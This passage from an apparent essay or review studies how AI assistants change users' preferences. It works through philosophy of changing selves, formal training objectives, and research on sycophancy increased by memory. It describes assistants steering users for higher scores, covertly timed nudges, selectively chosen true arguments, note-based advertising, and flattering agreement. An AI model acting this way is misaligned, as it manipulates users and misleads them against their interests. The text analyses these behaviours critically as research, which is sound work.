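Influence, as defined above, is a difference from a policy of doing nothing. Such a policy is easy to imagine in Bob's case, but "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning for an assistant that someone consults 20 times a day. It could mean refusing to answer, answering as briefly as possible or not existing, and each would affect the person differently.

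Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some content have the same problem of choosing a baseline. They have compared algorithms with a chronological feed, other recommendation algorithms, random posts, and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues also had to choose a baseline for their clickbait example. They treated showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit was somewhat arbitrary.

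The choice of baseline can change whether an assistant appears to have strengthened or weakened a user's preference. Suppose that after a year with her assistant, Alice has a 40% chance of still wanting to eat healthily. The chance would have been 30% with no assistant and 50% with a basic one that took her orders and never discussed her health. Her assistant strengthened her resolve compared with having none, but weakened it compared with the basic one. By the formal definition, it influenced her in both cases, and almost any useful assistant would too, because any difference in the probabilities counts.

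Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice but find it useful for theory. They add that developers should be especially careful about influence where the baseline is hardest to specify. This advice is sensible but gives developers nothing to measure. It would be more practical to name a specific baseline each time, such as last month's version of the same assistant, and report influence relative to it. This would show which version changes people more but would miss any influence that both versions share.

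This objection weakens the arithmetic less, because the totals for Bob compare two policies directly. Converting him scores higher whether or not the other policy is called "doing nothing". Similarly, the inequality in the horizon theorem compares policies that change the person with policies that never do.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give up on neutrality as a goal. They draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so an assistant in regular use will inevitably affect them. A July paper with the same title, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), describes influence on preferences as "neither bad nor avoidable". On this view, developers should try to govern how a person's preferences develop, for example by checking that the person endorses the changes on reflection and that manipulation didn't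 cause them. Developers would then not need to work out who Alice would have been without her assistant, but they would still have to decide whether to rely on the endorsement of the Alice who set the rule or the one who now orders burgers.

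## Which of a person's preferences should count

Bricker points out in *Prudence* that a person's idea of a good life at one time can conflict radically with their idea of it at another. Anyone who wants to do what is best for that person has to decide which idea to go by. This is harder for an assistant in daily use, because its advice affects which future self will judge that advice.

Two invented cases help compare the answers. Omar once lost his savings to gambling. In January, he tells his assistant never to place a bet for him, even if he asks. In June, he asks it to place one.

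Ruth is an ambitious surgeon who thinks that colleagues who leave medicine waste their training. For a year, her assistant praises her weekends in the garden and suggests that she work shorter hours. She gives up surgery, opens a plant nursery and says she has never been happier.

For Omar, keeping to the earlier preference means refusing the bet. For Ruth, it means staying in surgery.

| | Score for keeping to the earlier preference | Score for following the later one |
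|---|---|---|
| Omar in January | 10 | −10 |
| Omar on the Friday | −4 | 6 |
| Ruth as a surgeon | 6 | −5 |
| Ruth at the nursery | 2 | 9 |

### Desires from the past

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit asks whether a desire that someone no longer has can still give them a reason to act. Some desires depend on their own persistence. A person who wants to swim tomorrow usually wants to only if they still feel like it when tomorrow comes. Parfit contrasts this with a man who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it. He is now older and has no wish to write. The case for giving his old desire some weight has three premises:

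1. Fulfilling a desire is worthwhile because someone has it, whenever they have it.
2. The young man's desire did not depend on his continuing to have it.
3. The passage of time alone does not make a desire count for less.

It follows that he has some reason to write poems now, which most people find hard to believe. Parfit used such cases against the view that a rational person should care equally about every part of their life. Someone who holds that view must accept the conclusion or justify treating past desires differently. Parfit also discussed a rival, the present-aim theory, on which a person should act on the aims they have now. Carroll and colleagues consider this theory broadly equivalent to the initial-reward objective, which scores everything by the preferences a person starts with.

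The best objection is that the man has changed his mind. He wanted to be a poet because he thought poetry was the finest thing a person could do. If he no longer thinks so, the desire has lost its basis, regardless of its age.

Omar's case differs from Ruth's under this objection. On the Friday, Omar may still believe that gambling is bad for him, so he still has his reason for the rule. Ruth no longer believes that leaving medicine is a waste, so there is less reason to count her old ambition. But if a year of praise changed her belief without giving her any new reason, it is less clear that she has changed her mind in the sense that matters here.

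### Asking in advance to be refused

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. People make milder arrangements of this kind all the time, such as asking a friend to hold their cigarettes. The case for keeping to such a rule is roughly this:

1. The person foresaw the later request and asked for a refusal.
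2. They were in a better position to judge when they made the rule than when they want to break it.
3. Refusing does them less harm than giving in.

The second premise often fails. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to regard the man who asks as someone other than her husband. If he asks her in middle age to let him revoke the document, she has a hard choice. Only the young man could release her from the promise, and in his view he would no longer exist by then. But the older man may have learned something since, and he has experience of middle age that the younger man lacked.

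Omar's rule is stronger than the Russian's because Omar has already been through the state he is guarding against and knows it passes. A sensible rule would also include a way to cancel it, such as giving 48 hours' notice, so that it stops a Friday impulse without binding him for life. Alice's instruction to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food included no way to cancel it, which is partly why her case is so hard.

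An assistant could enforce a plan more reliably than a friend because, as Carroll and colleagues note, it can credibly commit in a way people can't, provided the user can't switch it off. They also observe that economists who study self-control mostly consider cases where the better choice is clear. Gambling and smoking are therefore poor guides to a case like Ruth's.

### Judging each life by the person who leads it

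Suppose you are considering marriage, and you know that you will prefer being unmarried if you marry and prefer being married if you don't. Whichever you choose, you will wish you had chosen the other. This is the starting point of Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*. Some made-up scores show the structure:

| | Married life | Unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| You, if you marry | 1 | 2 |
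| You, if you don't | 3 | −1 |

Bykvist argues that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it. The argument can be set out in two steps:

1. The choice should depend on how good each life would be for you, and that depends on your attitudes.
2. How you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to how good it is for you.

You should therefore compare the married person's score for married life, 1, with the unmarried person's score for unmarried life, −1, and marry.

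By this method Ruth was right to leave, since she scores the nursery at 9 and would have scored surgery at 6. Omar's result depends on how long his mood lasts. The refusal lowers his score by 4 points on Friday, but if he is calm again by Saturday, he will be glad of it from then on.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson that challenges this view. Someone loves their spouse, friends, work in philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments and leave only a desire to read about science, which the person would do obsessively and happily. They know the pill would increase their lifetime well-being. If each life is judged by the person leading it, taking the pill looks like the better choice, yet many people would refuse it. *Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) argues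 more generally that theories based only on future welfare do not easily explain why many radical changes seem bad for the person who undergoes them.

A defender could say that people refuse the pill because they are attached to their present selves, and that at six they would also have refused to grow up if someone had described adulthood to them. That reply is fair for ordinary change, but weaker when somebody else chooses the pill. Carroll and colleagues object that Bykvist's approach trusts the judgement of future selves, which is questionable if an AI system may have shaped them. An assistant that followed this approach would have good reason to turn Ruth into whichever person is easiest to please.

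There is also a risk of incoherence, as Bykvist warns in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, if people's desires determine what is good for them and their preferences determine what is better for them. In the scores above, the married person likes married life, so it is good for them. The unmarried person dislikes unmarried life, so it would be bad for them. But the married person prefers unmarried life, so a bad life would be better for them than a good one.

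### Experiences nobody can judge beforehand

Bykvist's comparison assumes that you can tell how you would feel in each life. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* argues that for some choices you can't:

1. To choose between two lives in the usual way, a person has to know how much she would value each.
2. With some experiences, such as having a first child, she can learn what they are like only by having them.
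3. The same experiences can change what she values.

So she can't work out the value of the experience in advance, and she can't tell whether to judge it by her current values or the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests she can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

One objection is that Ruth could ask other people. If an assistant found that 70% of surgeons who left medicine were glad they did, she could treat that as her own chance of being glad. Paul replies that someone who decides purely by such figures is choosing her life as if it were a stranger's. The surgeons also gave their verdicts after leaving, when their values had already changed. The figure helps with the second premise, but it doesn't help Ruth decide whether to judge by the surgeon's values or the gardener's.

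Omar's case is different because he knows what gambling is like. An assistant therefore has more reason to trust his advance instructions than those of someone who has never had the experience.

### Weighing the selves against each other

Richard Pettigrew, in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks that people can choose rationally in these cases by averaging. Each past, present and future self has its own scores, and the person gives each self a weight. If $u_i(a)$ is the score that self $i$ gives to option $a$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the person should choose the option with the highest

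$$G(a) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(a)$$

The argument for using a weighted average is that a person's decision affects all their selves, that each self has some claim to count, and that such an average is a reasonable way to combine conflicting claims.

Each person can be treated as two selves, one earlier and one later. If Ruth stays in surgery, both selves are surgeons, so staying scores 6 however the two are weighted. If she leaves, her earlier self is a surgeon who rates leaving −5, and her later self is a gardener who rates it 9.

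| Weight of the earlier self | Refuse Omar's bet | Place it | Ruth stays | Ruth leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | −2 | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | −1.2 | 2.8 | 6 | 6.2 |

With equal weights, the assistant should refuse the bet and Ruth should stay. At 20%, both answers reverse. The answer changes at about 33% for Omar and 21% for Ruth.

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the weights. One reason to give past selves some weight, which Pettigrew discusses, is that people benefit from the sacrifices those selves made. Ruth could open a nursery partly because she had saved money as a surgeon, so perhaps she owes her past self something. But this gives her little help in deciding whether that self's preferences should get a weight of 15% or 30%.

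Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward, but they raise two further problems. If a person reassesses the weights at every decision, their plans can become inconsistent. In January, Omar might give his two selves equal weight and plan to refuse the bet. By the Friday, he might give his January self a weight of only 20%, so an assistant that used his latest weights would place it. They also doubt that scores and weights can be separated so cleanly. When Omar scores a bet at −10, he has probably already taken into account that he will want it later.

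The method also works only if a point means the same to every self. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that dividing a person into time slices ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. Ruth, for example, doesn't experience her career as a negotiation between separate people.

### What makes a change legitimate

These views largely leave out how a preference came to change. People would probably judge Ruth's case differently if she had left surgery after a long illness and the assistant had said nothing about it.

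One simple test is whether the person endorses the change. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and Sunstein proposed counting a nudge as legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Ruth's change passes this test, but successful brainwashing would pass too. Pettigrew therefore suggested a stronger test, that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Ruth's change fails this test, as would many changes that people are later grateful for, such as a teenager's reluctant first year of piano lessons.

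If Ruth left because she learned that she disliked operating, one could ask what she would have chosen had she known earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this approach for changes that come from learning or reasoning. They point out that it doesn't work for changes that come from drift, deliberate self-transformation or adaptation to surroundings, because in those cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

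People may also endorse a preference because they have no alternative. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* uses the fable as a model of adaptive preferences, which people form without intending to because something is out of reach. One sign he discusses is that such a preference tends to reverse when the option returns. If the hospital offered Ruth her old post and she accepted it the same day, her contentment was probably adaptive, whereas declining the offer would be better evidence of a real change.

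This test can wrongly discount the preferences of people who adapt well. A runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury may love swimming and still go back to running if her knee recovers. The test can also miss adaptation that has become permanent. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that after choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. An assistant should therefore expect some people to endorse its advice simply because they followed it.

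Another test is to look at people's preferences about their own preferences. Omar wants to bet, but he may also wish that he didn't want to. Carroll and colleagues describe work by the economist David George, who judges people's welfare by these second-order preferences when their ordinary ones change. This suits Omar, whose wish to be free of gambling can last through the Friday. The test fails when both kinds of preference change together, as they did for Ruth. As a surgeon, she wanted to stay ambitious, and at the nursery she is glad to have lost her ambition. The dynamic-reward model has the same gap, since its reward functions score what happens but can't directly score a change from one reward function to another.

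Nora Ammann's account of legitimate value change looks at the process and doesn't require choosing between the old values and the new. Its reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Values can improve, so keeping them fixed is not a good aim.
2. Someone's old values and new values may each support themselves, so neither can settle whether the change was good.
3. People can still examine whether the person was able to notice, question and redirect the change while it was happening.

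On this account, a change is illegitimate if it results from harm to that ability. In Ruth's case, we would want to know whether she realised her assistant was steering her, whether it mentioned what she would miss about surgery, and whether it would have stopped if she had asked.

It is hard to say how much harm is too much. Good arguments, flattery and tiredness all affect a person's ability to resist a change, and subtle, sustained praise might leave Ruth free to object while ensuring that she never thinks to. An assistant that hid its encouragement would clearly fail the test, but one that encouraged her openly and cheerfully would be harder to classify. Still, this test seems the most useful one for a developer, who can check the conversation logs for what the assistant told her and what it left out.

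### Four objectives that limit influence

Carroll and colleagues test whether a training objective could avoid harmful influence without anyone having to define legitimacy. They compare eight objectives, including the real-time, initial, final and myopic ones described earlier.

The natural-shift objective, a close relative of the path-specific one, scores each step by the preferences a person would have had at that point without the system:

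$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Suppose Ruth had a 30% chance of losing her ambition even if the assistant did nothing. The nursery would then score 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 9 = −0.8 and surgery 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, so the assistant would gain nothing by steering her away from surgery. It would gain only if that chance were above about 61%.

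This objective fails in Omar's case. His urge to bet on the Friday arises without any help from the assistant, so it is part of his natural development, and the assistant places the bet based on that evening's scores. The objective can also fail to count harm the system causes. In the earlier clickbait example, the reader would have stayed trusting if the system had done nothing, so the system counts 5 points for every piece of clickbait, or 50 over ten visits, while the disillusioned reader actually gives them 14 in total.

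The constrained objective scores each step by the person's state at the time, written $R_{\theta_t}$ for short, but forbids the system to alter how those states develop:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This constraint rules out steering Ruth. It probably also rules out placing Omar's bet, since a win or a loss would change his state of mind, though his own rule doesn't depend on the result. The constraint is extremely strict because cognitive states include beliefs, so telling Ruth anything she wouldn't otherwise have learned could violate it.

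Developers could also choose one privileged reward function, $R_{\theta^*}$, and score every step by it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta^*}\Big]$$

The January function is a natural choice for Omar, but Ruth's case is entirely a dispute about which function to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but nobody can observe a person in that condition. Even when the function is well chosen, following it can lead a system to change the person so that they no longer have the preferences it describes. This happened to Derek, because the life that best served his ambition to be a poet made him hate poetry.

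The last objective, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ by the reward function $R_\theta$, the condition is

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Carroll and colleagues call this unambiguous desirability. ParetoUD then picks a permitted policy that no other permitted policy improves on for one self without being worse for another. The rule doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's, which avoids a weakness of Pettigrew's averaging.

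They illustrate it with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. With made-up scores:

| | Staying stuck | Cook | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

All three of Taylor's selves prefer either career to staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage one of them. But neither career is better than the other for all three selves, so the rule permits both and the assistant has to choose between them, possibly arbitrarily. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work might use methods from voting theory to share the gains among the selves.

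In most cases, a person's selves disagree more than Taylor's do. Ruth the surgeon rates the nursery well below surgery, so the assistant has to leave her alone. The table shows the best policy under each objective in four of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Bob is a sceptic whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana is a tired woman whose AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. In the clickbait case, showing ordinary news counts as inaction.

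| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shift | Inaction | Pushes him to write | Shows clickbait | Inaction |
| Constrained | Inaction | Inaction | Inaction | Inaction |
| Privileged | Depends on the function | Depends on the function | Depends on the function | Depends on the function |
| ParetoUD | Inaction | Inaction | Inaction | Inaction |

Inaction is a good outcome for Bob and Derek, but Diana might have been glad of the exercise. ParetoUD also gets stricter as the number of possible selves grows, because any one of them can rule out an action. Over several years, a user's preferences could change in many different ways, so at least one possible self would probably object to almost any advice.

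The result for Omar depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means not placing the bet, ParetoUD forbids placing it, because January Omar would score placing it far lower. If inaction means doing what an ordinary betting app does, ParetoUD forbids refusing the bet, because Friday Omar would score refusing lower. ParetoUD is meant to avoid moral judgements, but choosing the baseline requires one.

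Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade caution against usefulness, and that making a system useful requires deciding which influence on people's preferences is acceptable. They remain hopeful because people usually manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Roles and norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, think the difficulty comes from treating preferences as the target at all. Their argument runs as follows:

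1. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are not the most basic thing to respect.
2. Preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, and better information removes only some of the conflict.
3. Preferences alone can't settle which of the conflicting sets an assistant should follow.
4. Roles come with standards for how to treat someone whose preferences conflict or change.

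"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. It adds that developers already do something like this. Raters in RLHF mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. Their answers are evidence about a standard, although the field usually calls them preferences.

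In their description, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants or that a preference in one context applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make a better-informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It gives weight to the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people.

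These standards are reasonable in Ruth's case, where they imply that her assistant should have helped her think about her working hours, including what she valued in surgery, without pushing her towards the garden. They are less decisive about Omar, because respecting his values favours refusing the bet while respecting his autonomy favours placing it. One could reply that the standards still help because they apply earlier. In January, a good assistant would have asked Omar how he wanted to be able to cancel the rule, and on the Friday it could have followed his answer.

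The proposal has other weaknesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a definitive list of standards, and societies disagree about how far a helper should protect people from themselves. A shared standard may also suit unusual people badly. For example, someone who really wants blunt orders from an assistant might get a neutral list of options.

Moving to norms would also leave the incentive problem in place, because developers would still train systems on human judgements of good assistance, and an assistant could raise its score by changing those judgements. Carroll and colleagues note that a reward function can represent norms as well as preferences, though sometimes only if it takes the whole history into account, so the analysis of influence would apply to norms too.

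Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do discuss a partial remedy. Suppose an assistant's total score is

$$U = \sum_{t} R(s_t, c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the context at step $t$, such as the user's current instruction. The assistant can then gain by persuading the user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. Following work by Elliott Thornley, they propose an agent that ranks outcomes only when the schedule of contexts is the same, and has no preference between outcomes under different schedules. Such an agent would try to do well at whatever the user asked, but would have no reliable tendency to influence what the user asked for.

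Applied to people who change, the idea would be an assistant that serves Ruth well whether she becomes the surgeon or the gardener, without favoring either outcome. This would remove a motive for steering her, though the assistant could still change her by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

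## Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation with a user model

Nadia, the marathon runner from an earlier example, has a sore knee and tells her assistant that running through the pain will toughen it. Agreeing with her would be sycophancy if the assistant has medical information that contradicts her. Explaining why she should rest would be persuasion. The assistant could also wait until late evening, when, based on its notes, she seems to give in easily, and propose a day off without mentioning the knee. That would be closer to manipulation, even though the advice is good.

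### What separates the three

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It moves the answer towards the user, while persuasion and manipulation move the user. Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does that they can recognise and weigh for themselves. Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers still disagree about it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, draw four marks from existing definitions:

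- Incentive: influencing the person raises the system's score in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it selects the influence for its effect, so the influence is not an accident.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Of these, covertness seems the most likely to be necessary for manipulation. If Nadia knows about the influence, it is persuasion when she willingly accepts it and coercion when she does not. Coercion works by leaving her only one acceptable option.

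A model can copy manipulative behaviour from novels or internet text without being rewarded for it, and a system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn how. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use the word "intent" without implying anything about a machine's mind or excusing its designers. One way to look for intent is to change what the influence achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too. If an assistant stops flattering Nadia once flattery no longer improves the ratings she gives, it was probably flattering her to get better ratings.

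Harm is the most disputed criterion for manipulation. Making registration the default on organ donation forms can raise registrations because people rarely bother to opt out. Many people would call that beneficial, but it bypasses the reasoning of those who fill in the form, which could itself count as a harm.

Lying is only one form of manipulation. Someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane can describe several real, recent crashes and leave the friend with an exaggerated idea of the danger.

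Covertness also has more than one meaning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. By this definition, it matters whether Nadia knows the aim as well as the method. She could read every argument an assistant gives for a pair of shoes and still not know that the manufacturer pays for the recommendation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

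Sycophancy can also have several of these marks. There is an incentive if users' approval raises the model's score, covertness if users mistake its agreement for honest judgement, and harm if they act on bad advice. Whether there is also intent depends on why the model agrees.

### A reminder, an argument and an advertisement

Suppose Nadia's knee has recovered and her assistant does three more things. It reminds her to go running when her messages sound cheerful, because she is more likely to go then. When she considers giving up running, it picks the argument about her father's heart disease from many true ones, because she often mentions his illness. And when she asks for dinner ideas, it uses its notes to show her an advertisement for running shoes.

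| | Reminder timed to her mood | Tailored true argument | Advertisement from her notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Present if completed runs raise the score | Present if changing her mind raises the score | Present, since someone pays |
| Intent | Likely, if the timing follows its predicted effect | Likely, if the choice of argument does | Likely, if the choice of advertisement does |
| Covertness | High, unless she knows that it tracks her mood | She sees the argument but not the selection | A label reveals the payment but not the note behind it |
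| Harm | Probably none | Depends on what the assistant leaves out | Depends on the product |

The reminder is easy to make acceptable. Nadia asked for reminders, and one sentence in the settings could tell her that the assistant times them by her mood. She could then object or leave the feature on. But if the assistant offered her a subscription whenever she sounded lonely, the incentive would conflict with her interests, and she would have much more reason to object.

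The argument is persuasion if it gives her a relevant reason that she can assess. Good teachers and doctors also choose examples to suit the listener. But a true statement can still be manipulative, as the plane crashes show. If the assistant mentioned her father's heart but left out her doctor's advice to switch to swimming, it would be using a true statement to create a false impression.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe personalised advertising as a case where persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation. An assistant's advertisement for shoes seems fairly harmless if it is clearly labelled. Including the same shoes in a training plan as if they were ordinary advice would be more covert. Advertising a high-interest loan would be worse than advertising shoes, particularly if the assistant did so because the user had confided in it about debts.

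### Whether memory makes assistants more agreeable

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

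Each model answered without any context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
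| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For Gemini, a profile raised the rate from 30% to roughly 75%, though part of the increase may be due to the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply. Long conversations unrelated to the user also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. For these two models, part of the effect of chat history therefore seems to come from having any long text in the context window.

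A language model judged the replies and agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time. The researchers built their own memory profiles because the memory features of commercial chatbots aren't available for this kind of test. The lack of an effect in GPT-5.1 is encouraging, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT behaves with its own memory.

Jain and colleagues call this agreement sycophancy, and distinguish it from perspective sycophancy, where a model excessively mirrors a user's viewpoint. They asked two of the models to explain policies on ten political topics, and the students rated how close each explanation came to their own views. Chat history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

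Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested commercial memory systems directly. Their benchmark, MIST, has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral dilemmas with a widely agreed answer. For each question, language models wrote an earlier conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. The researchers then counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the answer the user's mistake implied. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

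| What the model receives | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The effect is large for the moral dilemmas and small for science. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 answered only 55.7% of the dilemmas correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. Each of the five models at least tripled its rate on these questions with at least one memory system. The conversations were synthetic and each contained a planted mistake, so the figures show what happens once a mistaken belief is in the notes, but not how often such beliefs get there.

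*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 models on 200 sycophancy tests. In each test, the model received a list of notes about the user, including a belief or trait, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of them.

A user should expect a smaller share of sycophantic replies than the 97% failure rate, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and counted a test as failed if any of three replies was sycophantic. If each reply failed independently 70% of the time, the model would fail $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97.3%, of the tests. The benchmark is still useful for comparing models and remedies. The failure rate fell substantially when the researchers removed the notes, so memory caused much of it.

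### Which stage of memory causes it

To find out which step of a memory system is to blame, Bensal and colleagues separated the effect of the notes' content from the effect of how the system presents them. The figures are for the moral dilemmas:

| | Presented as memories | Presented with minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| Original conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% |

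Replacing the original conversation with notes raised the rate by 10 to 15 points, and presenting the text as memories raised it by 4 to 9. Bensal and colleagues therefore attribute most of the increase to extraction. A typical system records what the user said but not the assistant's replies. It might reduce Nadia's chat to "User believes that running through knee pain strengthens the joint" and omit the explanation of why that is wrong.

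Other results support this account. When the assistant in the earlier conversation challenged the user's mistake instead of supporting it, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which seems to retain more of what the assistant said, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user also admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Short summaries of the conversation were no worse than long ones, so the problem is probably what the notes leave out rather than their length.

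Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, attribute most of the errors to a later stage, when the model uses the retrieved memories. For three of the memory systems they tested with a small model, Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of errors occurred even though the system had found the relevant memory. Some questions set a user's preference against factual evidence, such as a favourite laptop against one with better specifications. On these questions, the A-Mem system retrieved both the preference and the evidence every time, but the model answered only 26% correctly.

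These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because extraction can remove the correction and the model can then give too much weight to the belief that remains. Presentation also matters. In Bensal and colleagues' own results, the same conversation misled models more often when it appeared as memories.

The results differ more sharply for full conversation histories, which did little harm in MIST. In MemSyco-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user's mistaken belief on 18.7% of factual questions without any history and on 32.7% with the full dialogue. With the seven memory systems and retrieval methods, the rate ranged from 32% to 43%, so the best of them were no worse than the full dialogue. The results may differ because a full history protects the model only if someone in it corrects the mistake. In MIST, the sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas with the full history was 5.3% when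 the earlier assistant had been critical and 15.5% when it had been supportive. If an assistant agreed with Nadia in March, having that agreement in its history may therefore make it more likely to agree with her again in June.

### What reduces it

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. On moral dilemmas, they lowered the rate from 41.0% by different amounts:

| Change | Sycophancy | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
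|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that notes may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's turns too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Store summaries of the conversation instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Neither of the two better methods is ready for use. The researchers included the assistant's turns by labelling them as the user's, so the notes often attributed both the mistake and the correction to the user. The summaries had no way to update an old statement when a new one contradicted it, and would probably get worse over months. But the results suggest that memory can be useful without making a model this much more sycophantic.

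Withholding notes can also reduce sycophancy, but models then miss notes they need. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model a note only if the note was similar enough to the question. Their strictest setting reduced failures on the sycophancy tests from 88% to 14%, but raised failures on tests that required a note from 20% to 97%. Asking another language model to select the notes left sycophancy nearly unchanged.

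Xiang and colleagues tested the simpler idea of asking the model "Are you sure?" after it answered. Average performance fell by 10 to 28 points across four set-ups. A general instruction to be cautious with memories helped when a preference conflicted with evidence, but it lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have personalised its answer.

### When an assistant should reflect the user's view

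Those tasks exist because reflecting a user's view is often correct. Nadia's love of hills is relevant if she asks which of two races she would enjoy more, but not if she asks which is longer. MemSyco-Bench makes the same distinction, treating memories as appropriate for recommendations, advice and matters of taste, but not as evidence about facts such as which city is a country's capital.

A useful check is whether the right answer would change if somebody else asked the same question. The best race for Nadia may differ from the best race for her brother. The effect of running on an injured knee can also vary from person to person, but it depends on the injury, not on what the person believes about it.

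In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a user who likes concise writing asks for help with a team report that has detailed requirements. The preference still holds for the user's own messages, but the report has other readers.

Personal advice is harder, because the facts and the user's values both matter. Jain and colleagues suggest that some mirroring of a user's perspective may help there but is inappropriate in political explanations. An assistant could accept that Nadia cares more about finishing a marathon than about comfort, and still tell her that, according to the medical evidence, this plan makes finishing less likely.

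### Training on users' approval

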